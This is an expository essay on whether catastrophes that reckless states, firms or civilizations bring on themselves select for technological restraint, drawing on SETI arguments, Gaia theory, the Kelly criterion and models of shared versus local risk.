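# Do reckless actors destroy themselves? Self-inflicted catastrophe as selection for technological restraint

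## The claim that reckless actors remove themselves

Technological restraint is the choice not to develop or deploy an advantageous technology because it is dangerous. Writers on arms races, economic competition and the long-run future disagree about whether restraint can last among rivals. In this debate, an actor is a state, firm, lineage or civilization that chooses how much technological risk to take. Reckless actors accept a higher risk of catastrophe for faster growth or a better chance of winning, while prudent actors forgo those gains to avoid the risk. The usual worry is that prudent actors will lose to reckless ones. A less common reply is that reckless actors will destroy themselves over a long enough period, so whoever is left will be prudent.

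### The view it answers

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi states the worry in general terms. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future must differ greatly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have chosen if they could, but it need not be bad.

His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Thousands of years later nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. A band that refused to farm could not stop farming from spreading, and its refusal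 made its land easier to take.

Archaeologists disagree about why people settled and farmed. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006) cites evidence for a rival account, that people did so only when a changing environment made their preferred way of life impossible. That account explains why some people began farming. Competition could still explain why farming spread afterwards, and Denning herself notes that foraging survived in many regions until political circumstances forced those communities to change. Assadi claims only that the competitive explanation is plausible.

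Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government might ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage. States might coordinate strongly enough to restrain one another. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that local authorities could ignore their competitors. He finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of these. If reckless actors remove themselves, that would add a fourth condition, at least for dangerous technology, because nobody has to forbid a practice that destroys the people who adopt it. Farming doesn't test this idea, because it made farmers ill without ruining them. Assadi's definition also excludes the question, since he asks what competition will do if there is no near-term extinction.

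Societies do sometimes restrict technology to their own disadvantage. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and that they seem to have less energy and worse health as a result. He doubts that such cases will last forever. Technology has lately changed so fast that no set of institutions has faced one level of technology long enough for selection to favor the better ones, but selection may resume if change slows. The same problem weakens the claim that reckless actors remove themselves, because ruin has to strike repeatedly, under roughly similar conditions, before it can select for restraint.

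### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the reply needs all of the following:

1. Actors differ in how reckless they are, and the differences last.
2. Recklessness raises an actor's chance of ruin.
3. Ruin falls mainly on the reckless actors and spares the prudent.
4. It comes before the reckless actors have won.
5. New reckless actors do not replace the lost ones.

If they all hold, the remaining actors become more prudent on average without anyone persuading or compelling them. But any one of them can fail even if the others hold. Prudent neighbours may die in the same disaster. A reckless state may conquer everyone in the decades before it suffers a disaster, and an equally careless firm may replace one that destroys itself. The premise that differences last is also open to doubt. Some of the hunter-gatherers survived by becoming farmers, and Assadi warns that competition can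 change what actors value, so a prudent actor under pressure may stop being prudent.

Ruin here means a loss from which an actor cannot recover. Many disasters are less severe. A crippling loss, for example, takes a large part of an actor's wealth or power but leaves it able to try again. Five quantities describe the situation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The growth advantage: how much faster per year the reckless actor grows than the prudent one while no catastrophe strikes |
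| h | The hazard rate: the chance per year that a reckless actor causes a catastrophe |
| d | The fraction of its wealth or power that an actor loses in a crippling catastrophe |
| q | The fraction of catastrophes that are shared, harming everyone; the rest are local and harm only the actor that caused them |
| a | The rate per year at which a reckless actor reaches a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others |

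Ruin spares prudent actors only if q is small, and it comes before victory only if h is large compared with a. If d is small, reckless actors will survive even frequent catastrophes.

### Where the idea comes from

The astronomer Carl Sagan stated the idea in a well-known passage of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that Stafforini reproduces in *fermi paradox*, a page of quotations. Sagan imagines that on many worlds life arises, intelligence follows, and science soon gives the inhabitants the power to save and to take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive the dangerous period, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish.

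The claim assumes that ruin spares the prudent. This holds for Sagan's civilizations because they live on different planets, so one that destroys itself does not harm the rest. Rival states on a single planet lack that separation. Sagan's passage also includes the word "lucky". If some civilizations survive by luck, the survivors include reckless ones, and an observer cannot identify them from survival alone.

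Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have often inferred a civilization's character from its survival. They are right that a search will mostly find long-lived civilizations, because one that transmits for a million years is a thousand times likelier to be on the air at a given moment than one that transmits for a thousand. The weak step is concluding that these civilizations must be peaceful. In *SETI and Altruism* (Centauri Dreams, 2020), the science writer Keith Cooper describes and criticises the argument that they must have abandoned war long ago, since otherwise they would have destroyed themselves.

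Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, states this claim as strongly as anyone. He calls the combination of superior technology and inferior morals "dynamically unstable" and says it guarantees self-destruction within the lifetime of an advanced society, which he puts, with a question mark, at 100,000 to a million years. He offers no mechanism that would justify a guarantee. The timescale is also a problem, because a reckless civilization that lasted even a tenth of that time would have thousands of years to harm its neighbours.

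Lemarchand's essay builds on Sagan's notion of a "technological adolescence", the period in which a species can destroy itself and has not yet learned not to. In an earlier paper, Lemarchand tried to measure this period using projections of population growth, the record of past wars and the spread of democracy. He concluded that humanity entered it after the Second World War and might leave it some time after the middle of this century, and he inferred a lower bound of 150 to 200 years for the average lifetime of a communicating civilization. Denning questions premises that he leaves unstated. She asks whether adolescence, a metaphor from human biology, suits social and technological turbulence at all, and she does not see why Earth years should measure the stage for a species with other life spans and social cycles. Her first doubt matters most here because adolescents either grow up or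 die young, so the metaphor leaves out a civilization that suffers a crippling loss, rebuilds and remains as reckless as before.

The psychologist Albert Harrison reached a similar conclusion more cautiously in a chapter of *When SETI Succeeds* (2000). He calls it a guess that most advanced civilizations are peaceful. Several of his reasons do not involve elimination: abundant resources would remove some traditional causes of war, large powers on Earth seem to fight one another less than they did, and liberal democracies tend to avoid war. The one reason that concerns survival comes from computer simulations by the political scientists Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll (1994), in which states that started no wars but joined defensive alliances outlasted belligerent, opportunistic ones. Harrison adds that paranoid or selfish societies probably do not last long enough to make contact with anyone.

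In the simulations, however, other states acted together to eliminate the reckless ones, so the results do not show self-destruction. Harrison's real-world example is similar, since a coalition of other nations drove Iraq out of Kuwait after Iraq seized it. Prudent actors who depend on such coalitions need two things that anyone counting on self-inflicted ruin hopes to do without: strong allies, and an alliance that the reckless actor's new technology does not overwhelm.

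Another argument concerns growth more than war. In *Xenology*, David Brin reports a suggestion by William Newman and Sagan that truly advanced cultures would practise zero population growth, and lists it among the excuses "contact optimists" make for the absence of extraterrestrials. The suggestion is similar to the "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why an old galaxy shows no sign of other civilizations), in which societies that expand too fast collapse before they can spread.

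### Peaceful at home, hostile abroad

Even if old civilizations have stopped endangering themselves, they may not be safe for others. In Centauri Dreams, Cooper points out that a xenophobic civilization might live at peace with its own species and be malevolent towards life on other planets, or that a planet's peace might rest on a dictatorship in which nobody is free. Lemarchand suggests, but only as a question, that beings who had learned to coexist might extend that attitude to others. This is possible, but the filter doesn't require it, because it removes civilizations that endanger themselves, whether or not they threaten anyone else.

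The historical evidence for a settled peaceful character is also thin. Michaud and Cooper (2011), in *SETI*, interpret the human record as showing that civilizations are by nature neither hostile nor peaceful and respond to current circumstances. If they are right, the first premise is also doubtful, because recklessness would depend more on situations than on actors, and removing the actors who happened to be reckless would not change the situations.

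The objection also narrows what "prudent" can mean, because elimination at most favours actors that are careful with technologies that could destroy them. Such an actor can still deploy, without hesitation, a technology that endangers only its rivals.

### Elimination and growth

A type of actor can become more common because it grows or because its rivals disappear. The second process is selection by elimination. In a population of fifty reckless and fifty prudent actors, all of equal size, assume that nobody grows and that each reckless actor has a 2 per cent chance of ruin every year, with no harm to the others. After fifty years, about 18 reckless actors remain on average. All fifty prudent actors remain, so their share of the population has risen from half to about 73 per cent, although none of them has grown.

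Now suppose that no catastrophes occur and that the reckless actors grow 2 per cent a year faster than the prudent (Δ = 0.02). After fifty years each reckless actor is about 2.7 times as large as a prudent one, and the reckless half of the population holds 73 per cent of the wealth. The prudent actors all survive, but their share of the wealth falls every year. This is selection by growth, in which a type spreads because it expands faster.

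When both processes run at once, the result depends on whether one counts actors or wealth. Prudent actors outnumber reckless ones by 50 to 18, but the two groups hold almost the same total wealth because each surviving reckless actor is much richer. If the reckless actors' growth advantage doubles to 4 per cent, the 18 survivors hold about 72 per cent of all wealth.

None of the five premises involves Δ. All five can be true in a world where reckless actors keep destroying themselves and the few that remain hold most of the resources. Farming spread largely through population growth, and a culture that held its population constant, as Newman and Sagan imagined, would likewise lose ground to any neighbour that kept growing. The physicist James Trefil and his co-author Michael Summers, whom Centauri Dreams quotes, make a similar point with an old joke about two hikers who meet a hungry bear,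 in which one sheds his backpack because he only has to outrun his companion, not the bear.

### Survival without offspring

Biologists usually speak of natural selection only where things reproduce. Lewontin's recipe, a standard summary of the conditions, requires individuals to vary, to leave different numbers of offspring because of that variation, and to pass on their traits. States and civilizations hardly reproduce in this sense, and mostly just persist or disappear. The loss of reckless actors may therefore not count as selection, and calling it that may make the argument seem better supported than it is.

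Biologists and philosophers have debated the same question about the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's proposal that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In *Gaia*, Meynell and Lopez describe the standard objection that Gaia cannot evolve by natural selection because it does not reproduce and does not belong to a population of Gaias. They think this objection is misdirected. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, the biologist W. Ford Doolittle accepts that Gaia does not reproduce, but he proposes, among other things, widening Lewontin's recipe to count differences in persistence as well as differences in reproduction.

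Imagine many planets with life, none of which competes with or gives rise to another. Some have features that help life last. After long enough, those features will be more common among the planets where life remains, because they helped it last. That is the case for calling this process selection. The case against is that without births the population can only shrink. This kind of sorting can retain a useful trait that already exists, but it cannot build one, and it also happens to old buildings, which nobody thinks of as evolving.

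Unlike a building, a biosphere keeps changing while it lasts, so a survivor has had more time than the casualties to pick up, by chance, further features that help it survive. *Alternative mechanisms for Gaia* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) used a simple model to compare biospheres that could acquire such features with others that survived by pure chance. In the model, selection by survival alone could raise a biosphere's probability of surviving. Feedback from the environment to the biosphere sometimes helped persistence and sometimes hindered it. The result shows that the process can work in principle, but it is little guide to how strong the process is in any real case.

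Elimination without reproduction can raise the proportion of prudent actors among the survivors, but only if some actors were already prudent for other reasons, because it does not make any actor prudent. This is a weaker effect than the comparison with Darwin suggests.

In a population of one, no type can become more common at another's expense, because a single actor is always 100 per cent of its population for as long as it exists. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish selection by survival from sequential selection, which might still operate here. In sequential selection, a single system passes through a series of arrangements; the unstable ones soon break down, and the system stays longest in a stable one. One planet could go through this alone, provided that every breakdown leaves something to rebuild from. A civilization that suffers crippling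 losses might likewise become cautious after repeated collapses, but not if one of them ruins it beyond recovery. When a catastrophe strikes every state on Earth, the states are for this purpose a population of one, and the prudent ones gain nothing from the destruction of the reckless.

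## How large a growth advantage must be to offset a risk of ruin

In the earlier example of fifty reckless and fifty prudent actors, growing 2 per cent a year faster roughly made up for a 2 per cent yearly chance of ruin. In general, when each member of a large reckless group faces its own risk of total ruin, the growth advantage has to match the yearly chance of ruin. A single reckless actor, however, will almost certainly be ruined eventually, no matter how fast it grows. The mathematics of repeated betting explains this difference.

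### The Kelly rule

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands in her favour 60 per cent of the time, and a win pays as much as she staked. To maximize her expected wealth, she should stake everything on every toss. Each toss then doubles her money with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves her with nothing, so her expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per toss. After 20 tosses it is 38 times what she started with. But she has any money left only if she has won all 20, and the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. If she does win them all, she has about a million times her starting wealth, and that one outcome accounts for all of her expected wealth.

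John Kelly proposed in 1956 that a gambler should instead maximize the rate at which wealth grows over a long run of bets. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many bets she wins close to a fraction p of the time, so the logarithm of her wealth rises on average by

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. Pérez Marco (2014), in *On Pareto Theory of Circulation of Elites*, gives a short proof that this rate has a single peak, at f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.6 the best stake is 20 per cent of wealth, which grows about 2 per cent a bet. The rate falls back to zero at a stake of about 39 per cent. Above that, wealth shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favourable.

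The table shows the results for a gambler who starts with one unit of money and makes 100 bets.

| Stake | Long-run growth per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 39% | about 0 | about 1 | about 1,800 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 0.03 | about 14,000 |
| 100% | none (ruin) | 0 | about 83 million |

Expected wealth depends on the arithmetic mean of the multipliers, which at a 20 per cent stake is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. Wealth in a typical history depends on their geometric mean, which is 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4, or about 1.02. The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and it is zero if any possible multiplier is zero.

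Leo Breiman gave the rule a rigorous basis with two results from 1960 and 1961, which Thorp (1971) summarizes in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*. If one gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth and another follows an essentially different strategy, the ratio of the first gambler's wealth to the second's will almost surely grow without limit. The first gambler will also, on average, reach a very distant wealth target sooner.

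Betting too much reduces growth more than betting too little by the same factor. Half the best stake still gives three quarters of the best growth rate, while double the best stake gives no growth. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, note that gamblers and investors commonly bet less than Kelly's formula recommends, partly because even the Kelly stake allows very deep losses. Another reason is that they have to estimate the odds from past data, and errors in those estimates often lead them to bet too much. An actor that has to guess the danger of a new technology has the same reason to take less risk than its estimate would justify.

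### A single actor facing catastrophe

An actor that adopts a dangerous technology is making a similar bet against its prudent neighbour. Suppose that its catastrophes are crippling and, for now, that they do the neighbour no harm. Between catastrophes it gains on the neighbour at a rate of Δ a year, and each catastrophe multiplies its wealth by 1 − d. Over T years it can expect about hT catastrophes. The logarithm of its wealth relative to the neighbour's therefore changes by about ΔT − hT ln(1/(1 − d)), and the actor comes out ahead in the long run only if

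Δ > h ln(1/(1 − d)).

At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, or one catastrophe a century on average, a reckless actor that loses half its wealth in each catastrophe must grow 0.7 percentage points a year faster than its neighbour to make up for the losses. If it loses 90 per cent each time, it needs an advantage of 2.3 points, and if it loses 99 per cent, it needs 4.6. The required advantage grows without limit as the share of wealth lost approaches 100 per cent, so no finite growth advantage offsets total ruin.

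The growth advantage needed to offset a disaster is fairly small if the disaster falls short of total ruin. A state that lost nine tenths of its wealth once a century would still slowly pull ahead of its rivals if it grew 2.5 per cent a year faster than they did between disasters. The claim that reckless actors remove themselves is therefore much weaker for disasters that leave something to rebuild from.

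The calculation also assumes that the actor exposes its whole economy to the technology. Some technologies allow partial exposure, just as a Kelly gambler can stake a fifth of her wealth. Suppose an actor can confine a technology to a fraction x of its economy, so that the technology adds Δx to its annual growth and a catastrophe destroys only that fraction. Its long-run growth rate then exceeds that of a neighbour that abstains by Δx − h ln(1/(1 − x)), which is greatest at x = 1 − h/Δ. With a growth advantage Δ of 2 per cent and a hazard rate h of 1 per cent, the actor grows fastest by exposing half its economy, and gains about 0.3 per cent a year on the neighbour. Abstaining is best for growth only if Δ is no greater than h.

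*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) studies a population whose members choose between a safe option and a risky one, where everyone who takes the risk gets the same outcome. In one example, the safe option gives each individual two offspring, and the risky one gives either one or five with equal probability. If everyone plays safe, the population doubles each generation. If everyone takes the risk, its long-run growth is a factor of about 2.24 per generation, and if two thirds take it, about 2.31. The paper proves a general result: to maximize long-run growth, the whole population should play safe only if the risky option's average payoff is no higher than the safe one's, and it should never all take a risk that might leave no offspring.

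So selection for long-run growth favours moderate risk-taking over complete restraint whenever the risk brings a net gain on average and an actor can limit its exposure. A state can limit its exposure to a hazardous factory by putting it in one province, but it can't fight a nuclear war with only part of itself at stake. The argument that selection favours complete restraint depends on technologies like nuclear weapons, where any use puts the whole actor at risk.

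### Many actors with separate risks

In a large group of reckless actors whose catastrophes strike independently, about a fraction h suffer one in any year. Each of them loses a fraction d of its wealth, so the group loses about a fraction hd of its total wealth. The group gains on the prudent whenever its growth advantage Δ exceeds hd. With a hazard rate of 1 per cent, the break-even growth advantages are as follows.

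| Loss per catastrophe (d) | One actor | Large group, independent catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.69% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 0.90% |
| 99% | 4.6% | 0.99% |
| 100% | no finite advantage | 1.0% |

The economist Arthur Robson worked out how this difference affects natural selection in a 1996 paper. Heller and Nehama explain that a population grows at the arithmetic mean if each individual draws its own outcome and at the geometric mean if all share a single draw, even when every individual faces the same odds in both cases. They credit the result to Lewontin and Cohen (1969). When risks are independent, some individuals' good luck makes up for others' bad luck within the same generation, but a shared misfortune leaves the whole population to regrow from a smaller base.

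A reckless strategy whose growth advantage lies between the two break-even points can spread even though it is bad for nearly everyone who adopts it. Suppose each catastrophe destroys nine tenths of an actor's wealth, the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year and the growth advantage is 1.5 per cent a year. After 500 years a reckless actor has suffered five catastrophes on average, and one with exactly five has about 2 per cent of a prudent actor's wealth. Nearly three quarters of reckless actors are poorer than prudent actors. Yet reckless actors as a group are about 20 times as rich as an equal number of prudent actors, and the 0.7 per cent of them that never had a catastrophe hold around 60 per cent of the group's wealth.

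It is a strong assumption that reckless actors fail independently, because they often share what makes them reckless. They may run the same reactor design or hold the same mistaken theory about what is safe. If one fault destroys them all, the group needs the same growth advantage as a single actor. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, make a related point about biology. In their model, individuals whose reproductive risks are highly correlated look as if selection were acting on them as a group, although each behaves independently and mindlessly. Reckless actors with a common weakness would form a group in this sense, even without an alliance.

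Real populations probably face a mixture of common and separate risks. *To maximize or randomize?*, which describes a betting experiment on people, cites another study by Zhang, Brennan and Lo in which different mixtures led to different attitudes to risk. The experiment concerned whether people whose ancestors faced common risks might apply the same instincts to bets where the risks are separate. If so, an actor's caution may reflect the risks its ancestors faced more closely than the ones it faces now.

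The gap between the two means also depends on losses being large and sudden. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) describes a result by Robatto and Szentes that, in continuous time, common and independent risk lead to the same long-run growth if good and bad conditions only change the rate at which individuals reproduce, and if birth and death rates do not depend on age. This result applies to risks such as a lean decade but not to a catastrophe that destroys nine tenths of an actor at once, so common and independent risk still differ for the disasters that matter most to this argument.

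### How large a group has to be

Because real groups are finite, the arithmetic mean is a reliable guide to their growth only for a limited time. In the 500-year example, a group of ten reckless actors has only about a 7 per cent chance of containing one that avoids catastrophe throughout, and without such a member the group usually ends up far below the arithmetic mean. Yaari and Solomon (2018), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, show that the number of independent players must grow exponentially with the number of rounds for their average wealth to follow the arithmetic mean. They simulated a billion players who in every round either tripled their wealth or lost all of it, with equal probability. The arithmetic mean predicts growth of 50 per cent a round, but after 32 rounds every player had lost everything.

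Heller and Robson found a slower version of the same failure. Their model divides a population into dynasties whose members share good or bad luck. Even though each dynasty is certain to die out, the population can grow for ever if there are infinitely many dynasties, but not if the number is finite. In simulations that began with 3,000 individuals in 300 dynasties, if hardly anyone moved between dynasties, a few successful ones came to hold most of the population, so its growth depended on their luck. After a couple of thousand years of growth, the population declined and died out. Frequent migration prevented this by spreading the members of successful dynasties among the others.

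Being numerous therefore protects reckless actors only temporarily if their wealth is free to concentrate. As a few survivors come to own nearly everything, the group starts to behave like a single actor.

Mutual insurance can delay ruin. Yaari and Solomon consider players who have an equal chance of doubling their wealth or losing two thirds of it each round. The arithmetic mean of the multipliers is 7/6, but the geometric mean is about 0.82, so a player who bets alone gets poorer in the long run. Three players who pool their wealth and divide it equally after every round get richer. Similarly, reckless states that reliably rebuilt one another after disasters could survive with a smaller growth advantage than each would need alone, as long as their disasters did not coincide.

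Dividing into independent players helps even more than pooling. If each win with the earlier coin, which wins 60 per cent of the time, produces two players who bet independently, and each loss removes the player, the average multiplier is still 1.2. *Extinction in a branching process* (Sawaya and Klaere, 2013) gives the standard method for finding q, the chance that a line descended from one founder eventually dies out. Here q = 0.4 + 0.6q², and the smaller solution is 2/3. One founder's line has a one in three chance of lasting for ever, and with ten founders the chance that at least one line does so is 98 per cent. By comparison, the gambler who kept all her winnings on one bet had a 1 in 27,000 chance of lasting even 20 rounds.

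A high average number of offspring does not by itself make a line safe, though. Sawaya and Klaere show that a strategy can be almost certain to die out however large that average is. Suppose each individual in a line has a 1 in 500 chance of leaving 1,000 offspring and otherwise leaves none. The average is two offspring, but a line that starts with one individual has only about a 1 in 630 chance of surviving indefinitely.

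Recklessness can gain a further advantage when luck is inherited. Heller and Robson consider luck that parents pass on to their young, such as a good foraging technique. In one of their examples, 10 per cent of individuals draw a birth rate of 5 per cent a year and the rest draw zero. If each child drew a new rate, the population would grow at the average rate of 0.5 per cent. If children inherit their parents' rate and seldom draw a new one, it grows at close to 5 per cent, because the lucky families soon make up most of the population.

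A simulation in Stern's *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking* (2010) had a similar result. When the gains and losses from taking risks cancelled out on average, a cautious species outlasted a risk-seeking one. The outcome reversed once offspring could inherit a small fraction of what their parents had won or lost, even if a losing gamble left 90 per cent of individuals sterile. Neither model is about states or firms, but reckless actors that happen upon a safe version of a dangerous technology can pass it to their successors. Selection would then spread both the safe version and the willingness to gamble.

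### How long elimination takes

Even total ruin removes reckless actors slowly if it strikes them one at a time. Take ten that neither multiply nor gain new members, each with a hazard rate of 1 per cent. The first disappears after ten years on average and the fifth after about 65. The average time until all are gone is

(1/h) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10),

or about 290 years. A hundred such actors would take about 520 years, and ten actors with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 2,900. If one common fault destroyed all ten at once, the average wait at the 1 per cent hazard rate would be only a century.

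The last surviving reckless actor matters most in the meantime. On average, the others are gone by about year 190. If reckless actors grow 2 per cent a year faster than prudent ones, the survivor is by then nearly fifty times as large as a prudent actor that started at the same size, and it can expect to last another hundred years. Its eventual ruin does not settle whether it could use that size to dominate everyone else.

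### Competing for a larger share

Rivals often care less about how much they have than about how it compares with what the other has. In *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017) ask how an investor should divide her money between two assets to maximize her expected share of her and a single rival's combined wealth. The rival invests in the same two assets, in a fixed split.

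An investor whose rival follows the Kelly rule should follow it too. If the rival departs from it slightly, an investor who starts with more than half of their combined wealth should depart in the same direction, though never as far, and one who starts with less than half should depart in the opposite direction. Two investors with equal wealth should both stay close to the rule.

The explanation is that luck affects a large share differently from a small one. A dominant investor has little left to gain, so she protects her lead by copying part of her rival's bet, so that they win and lose together. The smaller investor can gain more from a good result than she can lose from a bad one, and she can overtake only if she holds something different. Applied to states, this suggests that a leading power with a reckless challenger should be somewhat more reckless than is best for its own growth,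 and that a weak state facing a reckless leader should be extra cautious and wait for the leader's luck to turn.

These conclusions hold reliably only if the rival already follows a strategy close to the Kelly rule, and Lo and colleagues exclude total ruin by assuming that every asset always keeps some value. Having more competitors may also change the result. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports simulations in which increasing the number of competing types in a finite population favoured riskier choices.

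Over an infinite horizon, the share of wealth held by the investor with the higher long-run growth rate approaches 100 per cent, whatever the initial shares. She need not follow the Kelly rule exactly, as long as her strategy grows faster than her rival's. A moderately reckless actor can therefore drive out an excessively timid one, and a moderately cautious actor can drive out one that overbets.

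### Short horizons and minimum sizes

A population that falls below some minimum size may die out before it can benefit from a high long-run growth rate. Biologists who study bet-hedging, in which a lineage spreads its offspring over several strategies in case conditions change, have usually ignored this danger and assumed an infinite time horizon. Tal and Tran instead model two lineages that face the same changing environment for a fixed number of generations. A lineage wins if it ends up larger than its opponent and never falls below an extinction threshold.

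With a low threshold, the Kelly strategy is still the stable outcome in both short and long contests, meaning that neither lineage can do better by changing strategy while the other sticks to it. A high threshold can shift the stable strategy, produce several, or leave none. Tal and Tran found these effects in simulations and left a precise account of them to future work, so their model doesn't establish that a serious risk of extinction always favours more caution. They also cite work by Libby and Ratcliff (2019) in which selection in a changing environment can favour bet-hedging strategies that ultimately raise the risk of extinction.

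When an opponent follows a fixed strategy other than the Kelly rule, the strategy most likely to beat it depends on the length of the contest. In a simulated contest between the Kelly strategy and a more cautious version of it, the two lineages could keep overtaking each other for several hundred generations before the Kelly lineage moved ahead for good. If states make decisions about dangerous technology over decades, the better long-run strategy may have no visible advantage during the period anyone observes.

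### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that, given enough time, a gambler who maximizes long-run growth will almost certainly end up richer than one who follows any other strategy. But he denied that every rational gambler should maximize growth. Someone who values each extra dollar equally cares about her average wealth over all possible histories, including the one in which she becomes a millionaire many times over, so her best policy is still to stake everything on the favourable coin.

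Thorp agrees with Samuelson here, and had already pointed out that maximizing expected wealth means betting everything. He recommends the Kelly rule to people who want long-run growth or want to reach a large target quickly, and says that investors with other goals will find it inappropriate. Very cautious people also have reason to reject it. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* instead judges stakes by average growth divided by its volatility, and for the same 60 per cent coin the best stake is zero.

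*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* gives a more combative reply. It treats the logarithm as a fact about growth over time, not a matter of taste, and warns that people who are free to choose any utility function can abuse that freedom to justify reckless behaviour. The warning is fair, but it does not show that someone who knowingly stakes everything has made a mistake in reasoning.

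Whichever side of this dispute is right, which strategies survive depends on what happens to the wealth of those who follow them, whatever their reasons. A gambler who bets everything each round may be rational by her own standards, but her chance of having any money left after 20 rounds is only 1 in 27,000. The relevant measure is geometric-mean growth for a single actor or a group whose members share a weakness, and something closer to the arithmetic mean for a large group whose members face separate risks.

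Samuelson's point bears on whether anyone could persuade reckless actors to choose differently. Some may underestimate the danger, and better information could change their minds. Others may know the odds exactly and prefer the gamble, in which case only ruin would stop them.

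## Catastrophes that hit only the reckless and catastrophes that hit everyone

The argument so far assumes that a reckless actor's catastrophe harms nobody else. But many dangerous technologies can do damage far beyond the actor that deploys them, and harm that falls equally on everyone cannot select for prudence, because it doesn't change how reckless actors fare relative to prudent ones. A catastrophe that kills everyone removes both types. One that destroys nine tenths of everyone's wealth leaves each actor with the same share of the total as before.

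### The break-even condition

Suppose that there are many reckless actors, that each has its own hazard rate h, and that a catastrophe means total ruin for everyone it reaches. A fraction q of catastrophes are shared. Local catastrophes then destroy about a fraction (1 − q)h of the reckless group's wealth each year, while the rest of that wealth grows faster than the prudent actors' wealth by Δ. As long as no shared catastrophe has struck, the reckless gain ground whenever

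Δ > (1 − q)h.

The table works this out for a growth advantage of 2 per cent a year and a hazard rate of 3 per cent.

| Shared fraction (q) | Reckless group's yearly loss from local ruin | Its yearly gain on the prudent | Yearly risk to everyone from each reckless actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | −1% | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2% | 0 | 1% |
| 1/2 | 1.5% | +0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0 | +2% | 3% |

The technology is equally likely to cause a catastrophe in every row, and the rows differ only in who is harmed. If all the harm is local, reckless actors do worse than restrained ones. If a third of catastrophes hit everyone, the two types do equally well. If half do, reckless actors do better, while each of them adds 1.5 per cent a year to everyone's risk of ruin.

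Reckless actors may not have long to benefit from their gain. Ten of them with q at one half together expose the world to a shared catastrophe at a rate of 15 per cent a year, which gives an even chance of one within five years. If the reckless gain half a per cent a year on the prudent, they would need about 140 years to double their relative wealth.

A much smaller shared fraction can also keep the prudent from outlasting the reckless. Suppose that the reckless actors neither multiply nor gain new members, and that each eventually causes one catastrophe and disappears. The prudent survive only if all the catastrophes are local. With N reckless actors and a shared fraction q, the chance of that is (1 − q)^N. For ten actors, it is 35 per cent if a tenth of catastrophes are shared, and about one in a thousand if half are. For a hundred actors, it is 37 per cent even if only 1 per cent of catastrophes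 are shared. A lower hazard rate delays the catastrophes but does not change these odds.

Shared catastrophes need not hurt everyone equally. A state with large grain reserves may survive a global famine better than its neighbours. But this advantage comes from preparation rather than restraint, since a reckless state can also store grain.

The same cancellation can occur in actors' decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race whose main example is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Every player loses the same amount in a catastrophe. If waiting would not change the danger, as when a rival would deploy the same system anyway, that loss cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. The players then race as if there were no danger, however large the catastrophe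 would be. An actor whose restraint would lower the risk still has a reason to hold back.

### How far real disasters reach

Reactor accidents do most of their damage nearby. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet Union had to evacuate the surrounding area and bore much of the cost, although fallout drifted over a large part of Europe. The loss was far from ruinous, and the plant's undamaged reactors were running again within two years.

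Laboratory leaks can fall into either category, depending on what escapes. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times during the Cold War, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), but none of those escapes became a global catastrophe. A germ that spreads easily between people can spread worldwide. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, points out that an organism preserved in a laboratory has already caused a worldwide pandemic, the influenza of 1977 and 1978, and that its descendants circulated for 30 years. That pandemic also reached countries with careful laboratories. How the virus got out is uncertain, though a vaccine trial is one possibility.

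Nuclear war is mixed in a different way, because it would devastate the state under attack as well as the one that started it, and the victim might be the more prudent of the two. Smoke from burning cities could also darken the sky and ruin harvests in countries that took no part. The states that caused the danger would probably suffer most, but a prudent state could count on surviving only if it were neither a target nor dependent on normal harvests. *International Races for Risky Technologies* notes that false alarms from American and Soviet early-warning systems brought humanity close to nuclear war on numerous occasions.

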